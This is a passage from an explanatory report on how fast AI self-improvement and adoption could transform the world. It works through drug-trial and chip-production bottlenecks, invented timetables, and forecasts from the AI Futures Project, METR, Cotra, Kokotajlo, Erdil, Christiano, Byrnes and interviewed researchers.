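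The slow 80% of the work may shrink, however. If a fraction $u$ of it remains, the project becomes $1/(0.8u)$ times as fast. Halving the slow work gives a factor of 2.5, and a tenfold speedup requires removing seven-eighths of it. The next table applies this to an invented 120-month drug project with three consecutive 16-month trials.

| Step added | Thinking | Laboratory | Trials | Approval and manufacture | Total | Speed |
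|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 36 | 48 | 12 | 120 months | 1 |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 36 | 48 | 12 | 96 months | 1.25 |
| Simulation replaces two-thirds of laboratory time | 0 | 12 | 48 | 12 | 72 months | 1.7 |
| Two of the three trials run at the same time | 0 | 12 | 32 | 12 | 56 months | 2.1 |

Simulation helps only as far as people can trust it. Epic's sepsis tool passed its developer's tests and then failed on real patients, and a simulated cell could mislead researchers in the same way. Before relying on it, they would have to check it against many real experiments. This would take time, but they would need to do most of the checking only once for a whole class of drugs. Chan and colleagues expect AI to depend more on slow, noisy or costly real-world feedback in biology than in mathematics or coding.

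Early drug trials look for dangerous side effects and the right dose, so starting later trials before the early ones finish exposes more patients to a drug that may harm them. If half of all drugs fail the early trial, half of the later trials started in advance are wasted.

Larger trials can also finish sooner when the result depends on counting events. Suppose researchers need about 300 heart attacks to tell whether a drug prevents them, and 10% of participants have one each year. With 1,000 participants the trial takes about three years, and with 3,000 it takes about one. But a one-year trial can't show that an implant lasts ten years, however many participants it has.

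Many projects can run at once, even if each takes a long time. With enough laboratories and patients, AI could start a hundred drug projects where people would have started ten. No drugs would come out for eight years, but then ten times as many might arrive together. Choosing better candidates would also help. If each candidate has a 10% chance of success, ten candidates give a 65% chance of at least one success. If AI raises each candidate's chance to 30%, the chance of at least one success rises to 97%, even if trials take just as long.

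The physical part of adoption is also slower for some technologies than for others. Chan and colleagues contrast viruses, which copy themselves and spread, with vaccines, which people have to make, distribute and give to one patient at a time. AI could speed up the design of both and still leave vaccines much further behind.

### Chips, chip factories and power

AI can also improve the hardware it runs on, and the physical delays in doing so slow AI progress itself. Forethought compares two hardware loops with the software loop.

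| Loop | What AI improves | Typical delay | Initial speedup from automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and code | Days to months | 2 to 20 times, very speculative |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing methods | Many months | Highly uncertain |
| Chip production | The number of chips made | Years | Probably the smallest |

A new chip design is useless until a factory has adapted to it and made a stock of the chips, which takes many months. Making more chips than existing factories can produce requires new factories, which take years to build. If, for illustration, each round takes six months in the software loop, eighteen months in the chip-technology loop and four years in the chip-production loop, a decade has room for 20 rounds of the first, six or seven of the second and two of the third. Each round of the slower loops therefore has to bring a much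 larger gain to contribute as much over the decade.

Forethought cites interviews about how much AI might help with chip design alone. The interviewees thought an AI chip designer working 100 times as fast as a person might make chips 1.5 to 4 times as cost-effective within a year, making hardware improve two to four times as fast as usual. A perfect design for a graphics processor, the type of chip most AI runs on, might bring a gain of 10 to 100 times or more. Forethought counts this gain, spread over two years, as a speedup of 4 to 14 times. The speedup is about 4 to 8 times if chips normally improve 1.35-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI used. By these estimates, a hundredfold increase in thinking speed would speed up hardware progress far less than a hundredfold, even before counting the time to make the chips.

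Forethought also expects chip work to be automated more gradually. Chip designers do more varied work than AI researchers and publish less of it online, so a model has less to learn from. Chip production is mostly physical, and robots must gain much of their experience in factories. A burst of software progress could shorten some of these delays by producing better designers and robots, so the hardware loops might start abruptly once the software loop has run for a while.

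Developers can get more computing power before any new factory opens by moving existing chips to AI training, but only once. If a quarter of the world's suitable chips train AI models, moving the rest to training would quadruple the supply, which could then grow only as fast as factories made more chips. Forethought thinks this shift might already be under way when AI begins to help with production, in which case new factories would at first do little more than keep growth from falling. The new chips would also need electricity, and without enough power stations and grid connections some would sit idle.

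## Timetables that combine the parts

If technology takes long enough to spread, the speed of self-improvement hardly matters. The invented timetables in this table show how long is long enough. Each one starts when an AI system can take over AI research, so it leaves out the time until such a system exists. In all of them, the first generation takes six months.

| Self-improvement | Time it takes | Total with 1 year of adoption | With 5 years | With 15 years |
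|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four generations, each half as long as the last | 11 months | 1.9 years | 5.9 years | 15.9 years |
| Four generations of 6 months | 24 months | 3 years | 7 years | 17 years |
| Eight generations of 6 months | 48 months | 5 years | 9 years | 19 years |

If adoption takes one year, self-improvement accounts for between 48% and 80% of the total time, and the slowest loop makes the timetable 2.6 times as long as the fastest does. If adoption takes 15 years, self-improvement accounts for at most 21%, and the timetable is only a fifth longer with the slowest loop than with the fastest. If adoption takes five years, it takes longer than self-improvement in every row, though eight generations take almost as long. A one-year delay is plausible for software, while 15 years is more plausible for a product that needs long trials and new factories.

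The number of generations matters much less if generations keep getting shorter. Going from four to eight adds two years when each takes six months, but only three weeks when each takes half as long as the last. But in the fastest timetable, the fourth generation lasts about three weeks, which is far too short for a pretraining run today. If each generation had to take at least three months, the four would take 15 months instead of 11.

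If the second of eight models were already good enough to transform an industry, and spread as quickly as the last one would, the time in the bottom row would be three years shorter.

### What the published forecasts assume

Most forecasts predict what AI will be able to do, so they leave out most of the adoption delay. They also start from different inputs, which in Davidson's 2023 model is computing power. Habryka explains in *AI Timelines* that forecasters using this approach estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative system and when developers will have that much, with better algorithms reducing the amount. In Davidson's model, AI takes three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs to being able to do all of them, which is between the two-year and four-year loops in the table.

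*AI 2027* is a detailed story with dates. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. The story's hundredfold speedup requires generations that shrink even faster than those in the top row.

AI Futures Project now publishes regular forecasts for a milestone it calls Automated Coder. An AI company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

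In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a method based on uplift in coding. If $u$ is today's uplift, $U$ is the uplift at the milestone, and $u - 1$ doubles every $d$ months, the wait in months is

$$t = d \log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

The formula subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Those estimates put the milestone 21 months away, in about May 2028.

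The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo took 1.04, from METR's second experiment with developers, as roughly a lower bound. The wait is 44 months starting from that figure, but 13 months starting from the average of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in April. The uplift at the milestone matters less, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months.

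The doubling time comes partly from the same staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the 1.25 is a median among the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey, so the real rise could be quite different. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time than the surveys imply, partly because he trusts colleagues who think uplift is growing more slowly.

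The AI Futures Project also made forecasts from METR's time horizons and from the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three methods gave similar dates for Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo a little more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three rely on the same model of how fast AI progresses and on parameters the forecasters chose by judgment. The forecasters concede that they may have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his own uplift figures.

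As a further check, the group compared events with *AI 2027* and found that progress had been about 70% to 90% as fast as in the story. At 75% of the story's pace, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The model gave a 70% chance of the milestone by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, lowered these to 60% and 80% because the model might leave out something important.

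All the August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't predict what will happen if developers or governments deliberately slow it down. The new version of the model also includes the training a developer must do before benefiting from better software, which makes progress after Automated Coder somewhat slower. In a quarter of his simulations, Halstead set a minimum of six months between that milestone and AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work, in case some research steps can't run in parallel.

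Chan and colleagues extend METR's time horizons to mid-2028 and tentatively conclude that AI will by then be able to do AI research projects that take people months. They use a doubling time of about three months. Starting from the 12 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon would grow to more than five years of human work by July 2028 at a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, it would be about six months. With a doubling time of four months, the 80% figure falls to about one month. The forecast of months-long projects is therefore fairly modest if 50% reliability is enough, but at 80% it depends on the three-month doubling time.

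In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Todd expected an intelligence explosion in three to four years if progress merely continued, and in one to two if it accelerated. He accepted an estimate that AI made researchers 1.6 times as productive, but thought this would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

| Forecast | What it predicts | When |
|---|---|---|
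| Davidson's 2023 model | From AI able to do 20% of jobs to all of them | Within about 3 years |
| AI Futures Project, spring 2026 (Kokotajlo) | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026, from the pace of *AI 2027* | Automated Coder | Mid-2027 to early 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 (Halstead) | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI does research projects lasting months | Mid-2028 |
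| Chan and colleagues | AI progress ten times as fast | 17 months after full automation |
| Todd, spring 2026 | Intelligence explosion | 1 to 4 years |

None of these is a forecast of when AI will transform the world, which would require adding the missing parts. If the loop starts in mid-2027, the fastest timetable with one year of adoption ends in mid-2029. If it starts in mid-2028, the slowest timetable with 15 years of adoption ends in mid-2047. Disagreement about when the loop starts accounts for only one year of that 18-year gap. Both dates may be too early, because an AI that can replace every programmer may still choose bad experiments.

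### What METR's report changes

METR's November report came out after all of these forecasts and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. thezvi calls that several months ahead of *AI 2027* and says the report led many people to expect faster progress. This is hard to reconcile with the August comparison, in which AI's contribution to research was well behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Either that contribution grew quickly in the autumn, or the August estimate was too low.

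The uplift formula gives a rough idea of how much the forecasts should move. Redwood Research's conversion implies that AI would have to make Anthropic's staff about four times as productive to explain the share of the speedup that METR credits to AI. Kokotajlo's figures imply an uplift of only 2.5 by November. Starting from an uplift of 4 instead moves the forecast for Automated Coder about five months earlier, from May 2028 to December 2027.

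That is a moderate change for such a striking report. The latest staff polls, taken literally, would produce a much larger one, because an uplift of 12 would put the milestone in March 2027. That result is a good reason to doubt either the polls or the formula at such high values.

Todd had said that one sign of a real acceleration would be if the next one or two big models were also above the earlier trend. METR's data suggest that Anthropic's were. Todd later extrapolated that Claude could plausibly be close to fully automating Anthropic's research by the end of 2027, which is at the early end of the range he gave in the spring.

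### What people expected in 2023

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that an intelligence explosion would be more gradual than people usually imagine. In the usual picture, humans do all the research until they build a superintelligence, which then does all of it. But researchers were already giving GPT-4 small tasks, and one she knew had put off coding for six hours when ChatGPT went down. She expected the next model to handle harder tasks, so researchers would delegate more, and each round would speed up the field more than the last.

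The general shape of Cotra's prediction has held up well. At Anthropic, AI has sped up research mostly by assisting people, long before it could do the research alone. But she also thought the feedback loop could already be starting when she made the prediction, and for two years there was little sign of it. In METR's first experiment, in 2025, experienced developers still worked more slowly with AI. It is too early to know whether each round will keep bringing a bigger boost than the last. Cotra now works at METR, and from her reading of METR's November report she thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi.

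In November 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil debated in writing for three hours how soon AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Habryka, who moderated, gives their median answers.

| Forecaster | Median wait | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI | 4 years | 2027 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 13 years | 2036 |
| Ege Erdil, then at Epoch | 40 years | 2063 |

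Kokotajlo and Cotra started from Davidson's approach but disagreed about how much training transformative AI would need. Kokotajlo thought developers could train mostly on short tasks and add a little training on long ones at the end. Cotra expected models to need more computing and more tinkering. Developers could still increase their computing power quickly by buying existing chips, but within a few years they would have to wait for the chip industry to expand. Transformative AI would probably arrive before that slowdown in Kokotajlo's view, and after it in Cotra's.

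Erdil's disagreement was about how far to trust the model. He gave it a 50% chance of including all or most of what mattered, and said that if it was right he would more or less agree with Cotra. If it was wrong, he saw no clear path to such AI and expected a long wait. That is enough to give a very late median. For example, if the chance of reaching the goal within 40 years is 80% if the model is right and 20% if it is wrong, the overall chance is

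$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$$

A reviewer in the comments on *AI Timelines* later found that progress was already well ahead of Erdil's median scenario, but that Kokotajlo had been somewhat too aggressive about 2024. Cotra wrote there that models had improved almost twice as fast as she had expected on tasks that take people a few hours. But she had also expected an assistant good enough to book her flights and do simple shopping, and there wasn't one. If it had arrived too, she said, her forecast would have matched Kokotajlo's.

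A year remains before Kokotajlo's median date of 2027 passes. Most of his later forecasts put Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone than doing nearly all remote work, after 2027.

A bet that Kokotajlo proposed to Erdil is easier to judge. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who has many ideas for machine-learning experiments but doesn't write code. He thought AI would probably be able to replace the engineers he needed within four years, and Erdil thought it probably would not within 15. Kokotajlo now looks likely to be right. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did the engineering well. They failed at designing the experiments and interpreting the results, but Kokotajlo had planned to do those parts himself.

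The debate also covered when humanity would use 1,000 times as much energy. A reader of *AI Timelines* noticed that Kokotajlo seemed to expect this four years after AI could do the remote jobs. That would take ten doublings, or one about every five months. By another commenter's figures, the fastest past doubling took 18 years, from 1960 to 1978, and people take five to ten years to build a large power plant. The reply was that a million superintelligences in control of a cooperative country might design an economy that grows far faster than ours. Nothing since 2023 has tested this. Kokotajlo did separate the date when AI could do nearly all work from the later date when it actually does. The gap between those dates is the adoption delay.

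### Whether weaker AI transforms the economy first

A related dispute is whether AI too weak to improve itself would transform the economy before a self-improvement loop took off. In an online exchange in 2023, Paul Christiano argued that it probably would. Language models were already bringing in roughly $1 billion a year, and revenue was growing fast. Anyone who expected a sudden takeoff from an otherwise ordinary economy had to believe that this growth would stop first, and he saw no reason why it should stop at $1 trillion rather than $10 trillion. Progress in deep learning had raised his estimate, from 25% to 50%, of the chance that scaling it up would soon transform the world.

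Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that a billion dollars proved little, because translation alone was a $60 billion industry and everyone knew computers could do some of it. He expected language models to level off after an impact perhaps as large as the internet's. He argued that they are good at combining ideas people already have, but can't keep inventing new ones, learning them permanently and building on them. Once someone knew how to build a system that could, he thought it might get far beyond human ability in a couple of years or less. He added that he could be wrong about the limits of language models.

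A takeoff can be sudden even without a levelling off. If AI able to run the loop comes soon, weaker AI will have too little time to transform the economy first. Christiano considered this the most realistic case for a fast takeoff.

So far there is no sign of the plateau that Byrnes expected. By Todd's figures, the revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. If that rate held through the year, revenue would rise from $1 billion in 2023 to about $120 billion by the end of 2026.

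Christiano thought a fast takeoff would be considerably less plausible once AI was worth $10 trillion a year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect the leading company's revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year. If the whole industry grew that fast, its revenue would reach $10 trillion in 2029, after most of the forecast dates for Automated Coder. If growth slowed to threefold a year, it would get there at the end of 2030. So if those forecasts are right, serious self-improvement will probably begin before weaker AI has transformed the economy. If Automated Coder instead arrives after 2035, which Halstead gives a 20% chance, weaker AI will have had plenty of time to transform the economy first.

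The length of the loop also affects whether weaker AI can transform the economy first. In the fastest timetable, the three generations after the first take only five months. If the first model needed five years to spread, it would transform the economy before the last model only if the last model needed more than about four and a half years. A better model should be easier to adopt, so a fast loop favours the view that weaker AI has too little time.

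### What AI researchers said in interviews

AI researchers disagree about these inputs. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

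Seventeen people described much the same path, in which AI first gets very good at coding and then gradually becomes able to do AI research. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. They disagreed mainly about what stands in the way. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path of small improvements, whereas academics more often thought major obstacles remained. Fifteen people distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and many of them expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, which fits what Kirgis and colleagues later found.

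Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. These limits would mostly lengthen the generations or add more of them. An obstacle that requires a conceptual breakthrough would instead delay the start of the loop, perhaps by many years, and faster training would not shorten that delay.

It is hard to say which group is better informed. People at the companies see new models first and discuss self-improvement openly at work. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies, and the companies have an incentive to impress investors. One academic said that raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", so academics may be more sceptical in public than the evidence warrants.

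Some of the researchers named evidence that would change their minds. One suggested watching for models that could do 40-hour tasks, which he thought might take another five doublings. At METR's recent doubling time of 89 days, five doublings would take about 15 months, until the end of 2026. Todd estimated from benchmark scores that Claude Mythos Preview had already reached about 40 hours in the spring. Nobody has confirmed this, because 40 hours is longer than METR's tasks can measure.

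Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer about deployment, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research internal, and a fifth expected a public release. The count in the abstract is higher, with 17 of 25 expecting companies to increasingly reserve such models for internal use. Anthropic's three unreleased models fit that expectation, though a company may also delay a release by a few months for safety reasons.

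The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those with no interest in the subject were probably less likely to accept. Ten of the 25 interviewees came through recommendations and professional contacts. A single author devised the categories for the answers, and Claude, which is made by one of the companies under discussion, helped sort people into them.
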